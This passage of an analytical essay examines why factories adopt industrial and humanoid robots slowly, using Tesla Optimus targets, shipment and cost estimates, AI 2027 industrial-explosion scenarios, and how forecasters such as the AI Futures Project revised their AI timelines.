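| 2022 | 2024 | 653,000 | 542,000 | −17% |
| 2022 | 2025 | 690,000 | about 600,000 | −13% |
| 2023 | 2024 | 600,000 | 542,000 | −10% |
| 2025 | 2025 | 575,000 | about 600,000 | +4% |

The only forecast that proved too low came out in September 2025, when most of the year it covered was over. The errors look modest because each year's installations start from a high base, but the 2022 outlook did much worse as a forecast of growth. It implied growth of about 7.5% a year from 2021 to 2025, while the actual rate was a little over 3%.

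The International Federation of Robotics now forecasts 655,000 industrial robot installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Its earlier forecasts made several years ahead were too high. If the 2029 forecast is too high by as much, installations that year will be between 670,000 and 765,000.

These forecast misses are weak evidence about whether factories are slow to adopt new capabilities, because much of the demand for robots follows the business cycle. For example, Müller's 2025 report attributes part of carmakers' weak demand for robots to disappointing sales of battery-electric cars, which left manufacturers with less need for new capacity.

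Robot counts are also a poor measure of AI adoption. An arm that repeats the same programmed weld counts as one robot, and so does an arm that uses a neural network to pick mixed parts out of a bin. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* describes robots that use AI to work independently as increasingly common, but the installation figures don't separate them from other robots. In the 2017 survey, most firms that used robots in production also used AI. The AI could have been separate from the robots, for example in a camera that inspected parts further down the line.

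### What slows factories down

A factory installed the first industrial robot, Unimate, in 1961. Sixty years later, Goldschlag notes, 12% of US manufacturing plants used robots, and 31% of plants making transport equipment did. Both robots and AI face several obstacles, most of which arise before the technology does any useful work.

A manager first needs a profitable use for the technology. In the 2026 paper by McElheran and colleagues, plants most often cited cost and the lack of a suitable use as barriers to AI, followed by a lack of expertise. The robot itself is the smaller part of the cost of a working robot system. The International Federation of Robotics' *Robot investment reaches record 16.5 billion USD* puts the value of all the robots sold in 2018 at $16.5 billion, or about $50 billion with software, other equipment and engineering. With 422,000 robots installed, the average robot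 cost about $39,000 and the average working system about $118,000, so halving the price of the robot would cut the total by only about a sixth.

Specialist firms called system integrators do most of this engineering, and Müller's 2023 and 2025 reports both describe them as often the bottleneck, particularly for small and medium-sized companies. If AI made robots much easier to program and connect, it would reduce the engineering cost, which is the larger part of the total.

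Small production runs make every fixed cost harder to recover. McElheran and colleagues use the example of machine vision for quality control, which is expensive to train but cheap to run. Suppose training costs $100,000 and paying a person to inspect a part costs 20 cents. On a line that will make 2 million parts, training adds 5 cents a part, so the system saves money. On a line that will make 20,000 parts, it adds $5 a part, 25 times what the person costs. The federation's 2022 presentation lists a continuing trend towards making more varieties in smaller numbers, so more factories face the higher cost per part.

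Short runs also produce too little data. If one part in 5,000 has a particular crack, the small line will make about four cracked parts in its whole life, far too few to train an ordinary inspection system. McElheran and colleagues cite an estimate that manufacturers generate twice as much digital information as other data-intensive industries such as media and finance. But most of it records normal operation, and it may sit in old systems that AI tools can't easily reach. Plants with cloud computing and predictive analytics were more likely to use AI, but plants with older on-site computer systems were not.

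Then the machine has to be reliable. A station that takes 30 seconds per operation performs 960 operations in an eight-hour shift. If it succeeds 99.9% of the time, it fails about once a shift. A line of 20 stations fails about 19 times a shift, and if each failure stops the line for five minutes, the factory loses more than an hour and a half of production. A coding agent with the same failure rate would seem almost perfect, because it can rerun a test within seconds and a failed attempt damages nothing.

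Safety rules add to the delay, and AI may lengthen it. When a robot repeats one path, engineers can check that path and put a fence around the robot. A robot that decides how to move needs testing in many more situations, and perhaps again after each software update. According to The Robot Report, the federation thinks AI-driven autonomy makes testing, validation and human oversight much more complex, and that robots need certification to international safety standards and clear rules on liability. Robots designed to work alongside people, called "cobots", were also slow to spread. Drives & Controls reported that they made up only about 3% of installations in 2018 despite heavy press coverage, though their share has grown since.

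Finally, owners keep equipment that works. Factories installed about 600,000 robots in 2025, but the number in use rose by only about 420,000, so roughly 180,000 dropped out of the count. That is close to the 172,000 installed in 2013, which suggests that the federation assumes a working life of about 12 years. If every robot installed from January 2026 used modern AI, installations matched the federation's forecasts, and robots left service after 12 years, robots with modern AI would still make up only about 43% of the total at the end of 2029. Adding new software or cameras to existing robots could raise that share faster.

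Of these obstacles, long equipment lives, certification and a shortage of integrators cause a true adoption lag, while low reliability and the need for thousands of examples reflect abilities the technology still lacks. Better models could supply those abilities fairly quickly, but they would do much less to speed up the replacement of a robot arm that has eight years of work left.

### China

China is the strongest evidence that factories can adopt robots quickly. Its factories had more than 2 million robots at work in 2024, about 43% of the world's total, after average growth of 21% a year since 2019. Japan had about 450,000, the next largest national figure in Müller's 2025 report.

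The growth in 2025 was broad, with increases of 16% in electronics, 38% in the car industry and 44% in metal and machinery, according to Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. The federation's president, Jane Heffner, credits a national robotics strategy that China began ten years ago. State support for Chinese robot makers can't fully explain the growth, because installations of Chinese-made robots rose 15% in 2025, which implies that installations of foreign ones rose by more than 25%.

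Several of the usual obstacles are probably weaker in China. Electronics factories, the largest buyers of robots there, often make huge numbers of identical products, which spreads the fixed costs. Electronics makers worldwide have also been adding capacity, and a new production line can use robots from the start, without waiting for old machines to wear out. The young American plants that did better with AI had a similar advantage.

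China still ranks 19th in the world by robot density (robots per worker), behind many richer countries. Its density rose 147% between 2020 and 2025, and at that pace it would take about five more years to reach Germany's present level. Part of this rapid growth may therefore be catch-up, as Chinese factories install kinds of robots that German and Japanese factories have used for decades.

Even at 21% a year, China's stock of robots is growing much more slowly than the use of coding agents. The stock takes more than three and a half years to double at that rate, while agents' share of GitHub pull requests more than doubled in six months. China's government wants AI to play a larger part from now on. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes the government's plan for 2026 to 2030, which turns AI research towards physical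 uses, with robots at the centre. The record installations of 2025 came before this plan began.

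## Can humanoid robots spread through factories as fast as forecast?

Humanoid robots, which have roughly human-shaped bodies and could in principle work in places built for people, are selling fast but doing little factory work. Companies shipped more than 38,000 of them in the first nine months of 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025. Only about one in eight of those shipped in the first half of the year went to manufacturing. Tesla, which has made the boldest forecasts, had no humanoids doing a meaningful amount of work in its factories at the start of 2026.

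### Tesla's targets for Optimus

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has been giving dates for its humanoid, Optimus, since 2022, mostly on earnings calls and at company events.

| Date of forecast | Target | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Production starting, he hoped, in 2023 | The volume production line started in 2026 |
| September 2022 | Ready to take orders in three to five years | Still open until September 2027 |
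| April 2024 | Useful factory tasks by the end of 2024, outside sales by the end of 2025 | Basic tasks only, no outside sales |
| January 2025 | Several thousand robots doing useful work by the end of 2025, outside deliveries in the second half of 2026 | No material factory use by January 2026, deliveries now expected around the end of 2027 |
| March 2025 | At least 5,000 robots in 2025 and about 50,000 in 2026 | No sign of either, and Tesla has not disclosed its output |
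| October 2026 | 20,000 robots a week after at least another year, outside deliveries around the end of 2027 | Still open |

The January 2025 forecast is the easiest to check. Musk said Tesla's internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 robots that year. He doubted it would reach that number, but he expected several thousand and was confident they would be doing useful things by the end of the year. On the January 2026 earnings call, he said Optimus was still in research and development. It had done some basic tasks, but Tesla was not using it in its factories in any material way.

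Tesla has since begun producing Optimus at its plant in Fremont, California, on a line designed to make a million robots a year. In October, Musk listed the robot's hands, durability and AI as unsolved problems (Fred Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Tesla describes the first robots off the line as production quality, but it did not disclose output, orders or sales revenue (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). The robot has about 10,000 parts, and the supply of the scarcest one limits how fast Tesla can build it.

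Even a sharp rise in output next year might not put many robots to work. Tesla's cars gather training data for its driving software, but it has no fleet of Optimus robots to do the same. It therefore plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy.

In April 2024, Tesla's sales of humanoid robots to outside customers were supposedly 20 months away. Thirty months later, in October 2026, deliveries to them were still about 14 months away, so the wait had shortened by only six months. If the date kept slipping at that rate, deliveries would start in 2032. This extrapolation is crude, and Tesla now has a production line that it lacked in 2024, but it is a reason to doubt the 2027 date.

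There is little sign that an adoption lag caused these missed forecasts. Tesla makes the robot, owns the factories and badly wants to show that it works, so low use there suggests that the robot couldn't yet do the job. Low use of Anthropic's own coding models within the company suggested the same about those models.

### How many humanoids there are and where they go

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Estimates of shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites estimates of 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, while a Chinese industry alliance puts shipments by Chinese companies alone at over 30,000. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000. The estimates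 may differ partly because firms define humanoids differently. Counterpoint includes the Chinese company Galbot, whose factory model is a pair of arms on a wheeled base.

All of these estimates imply rapid growth, and shipments are running ahead of analysts' expectations. Counterpoint predicted in August that shipments would pass 50,000 in 2026, up 210%, according to 钛媒体's *机构：2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%* (2026). It then counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, as DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports, so companies need to ship only about 12,000 in the fourth to reach 50,000 for the year. IDC has raised its forecast for 2030 by about half, to more than 750,000.

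Most of these robots don't do industrial work. The table uses Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026, from 杨 (2026), *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. The unit numbers are calculated from Counterpoint's total of 22,000.

| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, research, education and data collection | over 60% | over 13,000 |
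| Guiding visitors and retail | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

Factories worldwide install about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in half a year, roughly 100 times the 2,900 humanoids in the manufacturing row. The number of humanoids doing paid factory work is lower still, because some of the 2,900 are in pilots or still being trained.

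But the share of shipments going to research, education, performance and government data-collection centres fell from 83.8% in 2025 to 69% in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures reported in 凤凰网's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). If 2025 shipments were about 16,000, other uses took about 2,600 robots that year and 7,700 in the next six months. However, most of the growth in the third quarter came from shops, theme parks and public venues, where a robot that greets visitors can occasionally fail without stopping a production line.

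### What the robots do at work

The American company Figure has published the most detail about a factory deployment. Its Figure 02 robot worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for much of 2025, picking up sheet-metal parts and placing them in a fixture for welding. In November 2025, Figure reported that the robot had worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays, run for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts for over 30,000 cars.

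Each cycle of three parts was supposed to take 84 seconds. At that speed, 90,000 parts take 700 hours, so the robot presumably spent the other 550 hours waiting, stopped or working more slowly. Figure's accuracy standard was placing all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles. A ten-hour shift has room for about 430 cycles, so a robot that only just met the standard would misplace parts in about four cycles a shift. Figure aimed for no human interventions at all, but gave no full record of them. It said the forearm was the component that failed most often.

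Agility Robotics, another American company, has had its Digit robot working for the logistics firm GXO in a Georgia warehouse since 2024. Digit lifts plastic totes off wheeled robots and puts them on a conveyor. In November 2025, Agility announced that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes there. That is a modest workload, averaging fewer than 300 totes per weekday for the whole site over about 17 months. Agility did not publish a failure rate with the total.

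Chinese companies report using robots at more sites but give less detail about each one. AgiBot has groups of robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and Galbot's robot passed acceptance checks on a line at the battery maker CATL in March 2026. UBTech raised its 2026 shipment forecast for Walker S factory robots from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. One of its executives told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the robots were 30 to 50% as productive as people, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes. The company was aiming for 80% by 2027.

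All of these jobs consist of moving objects from one known place to another. They are useful, but much less varied than the work that is supposed to justify giving robots a human shape.

### What holds them back

Hands are among the hardest parts of a robot to build. The fingers have to be soft enough to hold delicate objects and tough enough to survive constant use, and Musk points out that they can't heal as skin does. Denain and Rivière count roughly 50 actuators (the motors that drive the joints) in each hand of the current Optimus, any of which can fail.

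Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, thinks robot hands are already good enough. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), he notes that amputees have farmed and welded with simple split hooks, and that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s. On this view, robots mainly need better AI to control their hands. A person operating the robot remotely could test this. If the person can do the job at full speed, better AI should be enough; otherwise, the hardware also needs work. But the test wouldn't show how long the hardware lasts, and Musk still wants to make sure that Optimus doesn't wear out after a month.

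Denain and Rivière point out that many warehouse and light manufacturing jobs don't need dexterous fingers. But for those jobs a humanoid has to compete with an ordinary robot arm with a gripper, which engineers have been improving for decades.

Batteries are a smaller problem. Humanoids typically run for a few hours on a charge, well short of a shift, but a factory can cover the gap by buying spare batteries or a few extra robots. A robot that works for four hours and charges for one is available 80% of the time, and UBTech's Walker S2 can swap its own battery in about three minutes.

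Safety around people is harder. An ordinary robot arm can cut its power and stop in an emergency, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over, perhaps onto someone. Standards bodies have been writing separate rules for robots that have to balance, and companies have kept robots such as Digit in areas closed to people. A factory that has to fence off its humanoids loses much of the benefit of using machines that fit into human workplaces.

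### The cost of a useful hour

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of workers paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. The price is realistic, since IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 ($740 million for nearly 25,000 robots) imply an average of about $30,000. But Binder assumes the robot is run by AI that can match a person, and he leaves out the cost of installation.

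For a robot at today's level, suppose that:

- The robot costs $30,000, and engineering and installation cost another $60,000, the same ratio as for ordinary industrial robots.
- It lasts two years, and upkeep and electricity cost $15,000 a year.
- The factory schedules it for 4,000 hours a year, and it is available for 80% of them.
- One worker paid $30 an hour watches ten robots, which adds $12,000 a year per robot.
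- It works at 40% of a person's speed, the middle of UBTech's range.

The robot costs $45,000 + $15,000 + $12,000 = $72,000 a year. In that year it does as much work as a person would in 4,000 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 1,280 hours, so the equivalent of one hour of human work costs about $56.

| Change to the assumptions | Cost per useful hour |
|---|---|
| None | $56 |
| The robot's own price halves | $50 |
| It lasts five years | $35 |
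| It works at 80% of a person's speed | $28 |
| It lasts five years and works at 80% of a person's speed | $18 |

As with ordinary industrial robots, cutting the price of the machine saves little. Doubling its speed would halve the cost of the work it does, and better AI could provide much of that speed and reduce the supervision needed. The upkeep and lifespan figures are guesses, since few humanoids have worked long enough to measure either. Where factory labour costs $10 an hour, none of these robots would save money, which is a problem for an industry that ships most of its robots in China.

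### How AI could shorten the delay

So far, people have designed the robots and organised the factories. The opposing argument is that far more capable AI would take over both jobs, so past adoption times would be a poor guide to future ones.

In *AI 2027*, a superintelligent AI starts transforming the economy in 2028. The American and Chinese governments create special economic zones with few regulations, where AI directs human workers in every detail of building factories. Existing factories switch to making robots. These robots help build better factories, which then make better robots. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

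The scenario's precedent is the Second World War, when countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, describes the best-known case, Ford's Willow Run plant, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025). Three years after the US government asked Ford for a bomber factory, the plant was producing a bomber every hour. Ford had nearly unlimited money, government support, talented managers and an existing workforce. Alexander expects a superintelligence to get all of these. He notes that in 2025 OpenAI was worth more than all US carmakers combined, excluding Tesla, so it could have bought Ford.

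*AI 2027* assumes that a million superintelligences could convert factories about five times as fast as people did in the Second World War. Alexander gives a looser comparison of one year instead of three, and says he is sceptical even of that.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the process an "industrial explosion" and divides it into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which Forethought thinks could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and with today's physical technology the system of robots and factories could copy itself about once a year. In the third, molecular-scale machines could copy themselves in days or weeks. *AI 2027* broadly agrees, and estimates that an economy run by robots alone would double in about a year, or less while it can still trade with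 the human economy.

The scenario supports that figure partly with a rough calculation about a car factory. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 750,000 cars a year at two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, and the plant probably weighs well under a million tons, so it produces more than its own weight in a year. But a car plant mostly assembles parts from other companies, which in turn depend on companies that mine and refine the materials. To copy itself, an economy also has to reproduce all of those suppliers and the power stations that supply them.

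Binder's calculation includes the suppliers. He combines the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, with data on the equipment and buildings each industry needs. He then calculates the fastest the system could grow if it made its own workers and reinvested everything. Output would double about once a year, or in "well under two years" once he allows for construction times. If half the output went to consumption, it would double every 20 months.

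The US economy grows far more slowly than this mainly because it consumes about four fifths of what it produces. Building more factories is pointless without people to staff them, and Binder's robots remove that limit. His result depends on AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, but not on new inventions or superintelligence. Such AI is still a very large assumption, and he says current systems are not close to it.

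He argues that production can still grow a lot even if some tasks resist automation. If people still have to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. This works if the remaining task needs only more people, but less well if it involves waiting, such as running a new furnace for months before anyone trusts it.

### Factories, gears and shipments to date

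Tesla is converting part of its Fremont car factory to make humanoids. Musk announced in January 2026 that Tesla would stop making its Model S and Model X there and use the space for Optimus. Production had started by October, nine months later, and he expects the line to take at least another year to reach full speed, for a total of at least 21 months from the announcement. At five times the speed, the conversion would take a little over four months. Making a million robots a month would require 12 such lines.

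Much of Tesla's delay comes from repeated design changes, and a superintelligent engineer might settle the design quickly. Ford had this advantage at Willow Run, because another company had already designed the bomber it made there. Machine installation and parts deliveries would be harder to speed up. Denain and Rivière find that building a new factory takes at least 6 to 9 months in China and usually two years or more in the West, and that refitting a US car plant takes 6 to 10 months. In *AI 2027*, the zones reach a million robots a month within about six months of mid-2028. That is as fast as the quickest refit and leaves no time for production to build up.

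Floor space and labour are not the main obstacles. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. A government that cared enough could find that many workers.

Parts are a tighter limit, especially precision reducers, the gears that convert a motor's speed into the force a joint needs. The world now makes enough suitable reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if every one went into humanoids. Building a million humanoids a month would take 24 times as many. Hands as complex as those of Optimus could raise the number of reducers each robot needs threefold or more.

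The world can make more reducers, since they don't need the extreme precision of computer chips, and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand. They think companies could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, but that more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. With luck, ordinary managers could therefore reach the 12 million a year in *AI 2027* in about three years, while the scenario gets there about one year after superintelligence arrives.

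Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out superintelligent managers and robots that build robots, so their estimates can't refute the scenario, but they show how much of the work superintelligence would have to speed up. Their wartime cases are also less encouraging than Willow Run alone. Annual growth in US fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, which is impressive but well short of a fivefold speed-up. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with huge government funding.

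The figure of a million robots a month in *AI 2027* is striking only if it refers to machines that can do a factory worker's job. Companies already make 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners, so total robot production passed a million a month long ago. But companies make fewer than 50,000 robot arms a month, and that number has been doubling only about every eight years.

Humanoid shipments were running at about 64,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026. Reaching 12 million a year would take between seven and eight doublings. Production doubled every six months from 2022 to 2025, and at that pace shipments would reach 12 million in 2030. Denain and Rivière expect growth to slow to a doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, which would delay this to 2032. Reaching 12 million by the end of 2028 would require a doubling time of under four months. This trend is weak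 evidence in either direction, because most buyers so far have wanted robots for research or display, and robots that could do most manual work would sell to a different market.

Even with a short doubling time, robot-run industry could also take years to match the size of the present economy. If it starts at a thousandth of that size, it has to double ten times, which takes ten years at one doubling a year. Converting existing factories would give it a larger start, and buying parts and machines from the rest of the economy would speed up the early doublings. Binder's own model of the transition allows for this, and total output still takes several years to double. In the model, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second, while robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

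## How much should an adoption lag change a timeline forecast?

An adoption lag delays AI's effects on the economy by its full length, but it delays improvements in AI's abilities only if it leaves AI companies with less money or data for building better models. There is little sign of that so far. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the group behind *AI 2027* brought its main forecasts forward by two years or more, mostly because of what AI could do and how fast Anthropic's research was moving. Adoption by ordinary firms was a minor reason.

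### Ability plus lag

The simplest model is

date of effect = date of ability + adoption lag

Suppose AI will be able to do most of a company's accounting in 2030, and companies will take 5 years to hand the work over. They will finish in 2035. If new evidence shows that the handover will take 12 years, the forecast for finishing it moves to 2042, but the forecast for when AI will be able to do the work stays at 2030.

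Slow adoption could also delay the ability, for example by leaving less money for research. Suppose each extra year of lag delays the ability by a tenth of a year. Seven extra years of lag would then move the ability to late 2030 and the effect to late 2042, so the effect would move 11 times as far.

The lag can also depend on what the AI can do, so a forecaster who expects very capable AI in 2030 shouldn't simply add today's lag to that date.

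### How slow adoption could slow AI progress

Adoption affects AI's abilities mainly through money, because AI companies pay for computing power with sales and investors' money. Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), is built around a loop in which investment buys computing power, which makes AI more capable and lets it automate more work, and that encourages further investment. The model also includes adjustment costs, which make very rapid investment expensive. The three main ingredients *GATE* lists don't include a separate delay between AI being able to do a task and firms using it. Anyone who expects a long adoption lag may need to add it to the model's dates for economic effects.

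A rough calculation shows how much a funding shortfall could matter. If computing power triples each year and AI gives researchers no further help, Greenblatt's formula makes research speed grow by a factor g of 3^0.45, or about 1.64, a year. Suppose an ability is 10 years' work away at today's speed. The time it takes, T, solves

(g^T − 1) / ln(g) = 10

| Yearly growth in computing power | Yearly growth in research speed (g) | Time to do 10 years' work |
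|---|---|---|
| Triples | 1.64 | 3.6 years |
| Doubles | 1.37 | 4.5 years |
| Rises by half | 1.20 | 5.7 years |
| None | 1 | 10 years |

If slow sales cut growth from tripling to doubling, the ability would arrive about a year late, and if they stopped growth altogether, more than six years late. The calculation leaves out the direct benefit of training larger models, so it probably understates the delay.

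The US think tank CSIS worries about such a shortfall in *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious*, which finds comparatively little evidence that business uses are emerging fast enough to sustain spending on data centres, and cites low adoption in Census surveys. But funding depends on how much customers pay, and the Census figures show only how many firms use AI at all. Claude Code reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

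Revenue has also grown faster than forecasters expected. The AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked people to predict AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the results. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) points out that the leading AI companies' combined revenue was about twice the prediction. The same forecasters expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best score was 81%. On these two measures, the results were the opposite of the usual story that adoption lags behind ability.

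Steve Newman debated what this revenue means with two of the *AI 2027* forecasters in the comments on an article on his blog, Second Thoughts. One of them, Eli Lifland, thought the revenue trend should count for far more than anecdotes about firms struggling to integrate AI. Newman put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue at around $60 billion in the first half of 2026. He called that "crazy high" for such a young technology, but also very low for AI as powerful as its benchmark scores imply. Both can be true, but for funding, the growth in revenue matters more than how far it falls short of what the benchmarks imply.

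More customers can slow research for a while, because they use chips that researchers could have used. AI companies commit to data centres a year or two ahead, so a bad year for sales would reduce research mainly in later years.

Slow adoption could also delay AI progress by limiting the data available for training. If Narayanan is right that AI now has to learn by doing, fewer users mean fewer chances to learn. Lifland guesses that data shortages would lengthen his timeline "a bit", at least where it's hard to rely fully on AI-generated data. How much customers' data matters probably depends on how easily a computer can check the work.

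Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can handle software tasks about 20 times as long as those on METR's standard tests when the results are easy to check. The author had expected a factor of 4, and now expects faster progress in 2026 as a result. For ordinary work inside AI companies, the tasks AI can handle are only a third to a half as long as on METR's tests. An AI company can generate and check easy-to-check practice tasks without customers, so slow adoption should hold back progress in coding only a little. It should hold back progress more in office work, where success is harder to check, and more still in robotics, where practice needs machines.

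### How to update on a missed forecast

All the probabilities in this example are invented. A forecaster initially thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will be doing nearly all AI research by 2030, then gets three pieces of news.

| News | Chance of this news if AI research is automated by 2030 | Chance if it isn't | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes less code than an executive forecast | 60% | 90% | 40% |
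| AI's share of code then surges | 80% | 40% | 57% |
| Factories are slow to adopt AI | 90% | 95% | 56% |

We update on the missed forecast by multiplying each starting probability by the chance of that news in each case. That gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 if the forecast is true and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 if it is false, so the new probability that it is true is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45), or 40%. Updating on the surge in the same way gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which raises the probability to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.24), or 57%.

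Slow adoption in factories barely changes the forecast because an AI company can automate its research without them, so slow adoption was almost as likely whether the forecast is right or wrong. It matters much more to a forecast about physical output. Suppose the forecaster also gives a 50% chance that AI and robots will double US factory output by 2035. Slow adoption in factories might be 50% likely if that is true and 95% likely if it isn't. The forecast then falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.475), or 34%.

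How much a missed forecast matters also depends on who made it. If the executive usually names dates that are too early, a miss might be 85% likely even if AI research will be automated by 2030, and 90% likely if it won't be. The miss would then lower the probability of automation by 2030 only from 50% to 49%.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project's main forecasters are Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, joined in 2026 by Brendan Halstead. They forecast several milestones:

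- An automated coder is AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher is AI so good that the company would rather rely on it alone than have the best human researchers and no AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date | Median or main forecast | Main stated reason for the change | Part played by adoption |
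|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) | New forecasting model | Starting point for this comparison |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) | AI was completing longer coding tasks | Supporting evidence, from revenue |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New ways of estimating the date | Revenue became one of three inputs |
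| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (all forecasters) | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic | Use inside Anthropic only |

The April change came mainly from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model impressed him. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, that cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months. His date moved by roughly a year and a half, so about a third of the change may have come from his judgement of Opus 4.6.

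By August the group wanted a method that relied less on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes two, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies, and the first method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. If uplift today is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

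A reader objected that a speed-up doesn't show that a company could do without its programmers. If AI did 95% of the coding instantly and people did the other 5%, coding would be 20 times as fast, but it would still stop if the people left.

The revenue method relies on a past trend in which a leading company's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points its models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that trend to the revenue they expect a company to have when it first builds an automated coder. But revenue depends on adoption as well as ability. If customers took longer to buy equally good models, the method would give a later date for the automated coder, even if the models were improving just as fast. The forecasters give more weight to uplift, partly because it measures coding ability more directly.

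In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, and from this they calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They now give a 35 to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

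They also tried simpler extrapolations. Extending the recent rate of progress without further acceleration gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extending the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7, the median was February 2027. The forecast can therefore put the milestone in 2027 or 2028 without assuming a runaway process.

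The November change depends heavily on evidence from one company. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. If it were 1.3 times, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times, and much of the reason for the November change would disappear. METR also writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

A modeling choice can change a forecast more than any of this news. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a model with 8 parameters. It notes that the AI Futures Project's original model had 33, and that changing just one, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

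Since August, the group's forecasts have assumed that AI companies move as fast as is technically feasible, so a government pause or a company's decision to slow down would delay the real dates without making the forecasts wrong.

### How *AI 2027* has scored so far

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario's dated predictions by estimating, for each measure, how fast the world was moving compared with the scenario, where 100% means on pace. The overall figure was about 65% in February 2026 and 70 to 90% by August.

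The grading starts in April 2025, and the scenario reaches an automated coder about 1.75 years later, at the start of 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, that takes 1.75 / 0.75 = 2.33 years, which gives mid-2027. At 60%, it gives early 2028.

The overall figure combines very different results. *AI 2027* predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The averaging method also matters. The February grade was 58 to 66% when each category counted equally, but the median across individual predictions was 84%, partly because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace.

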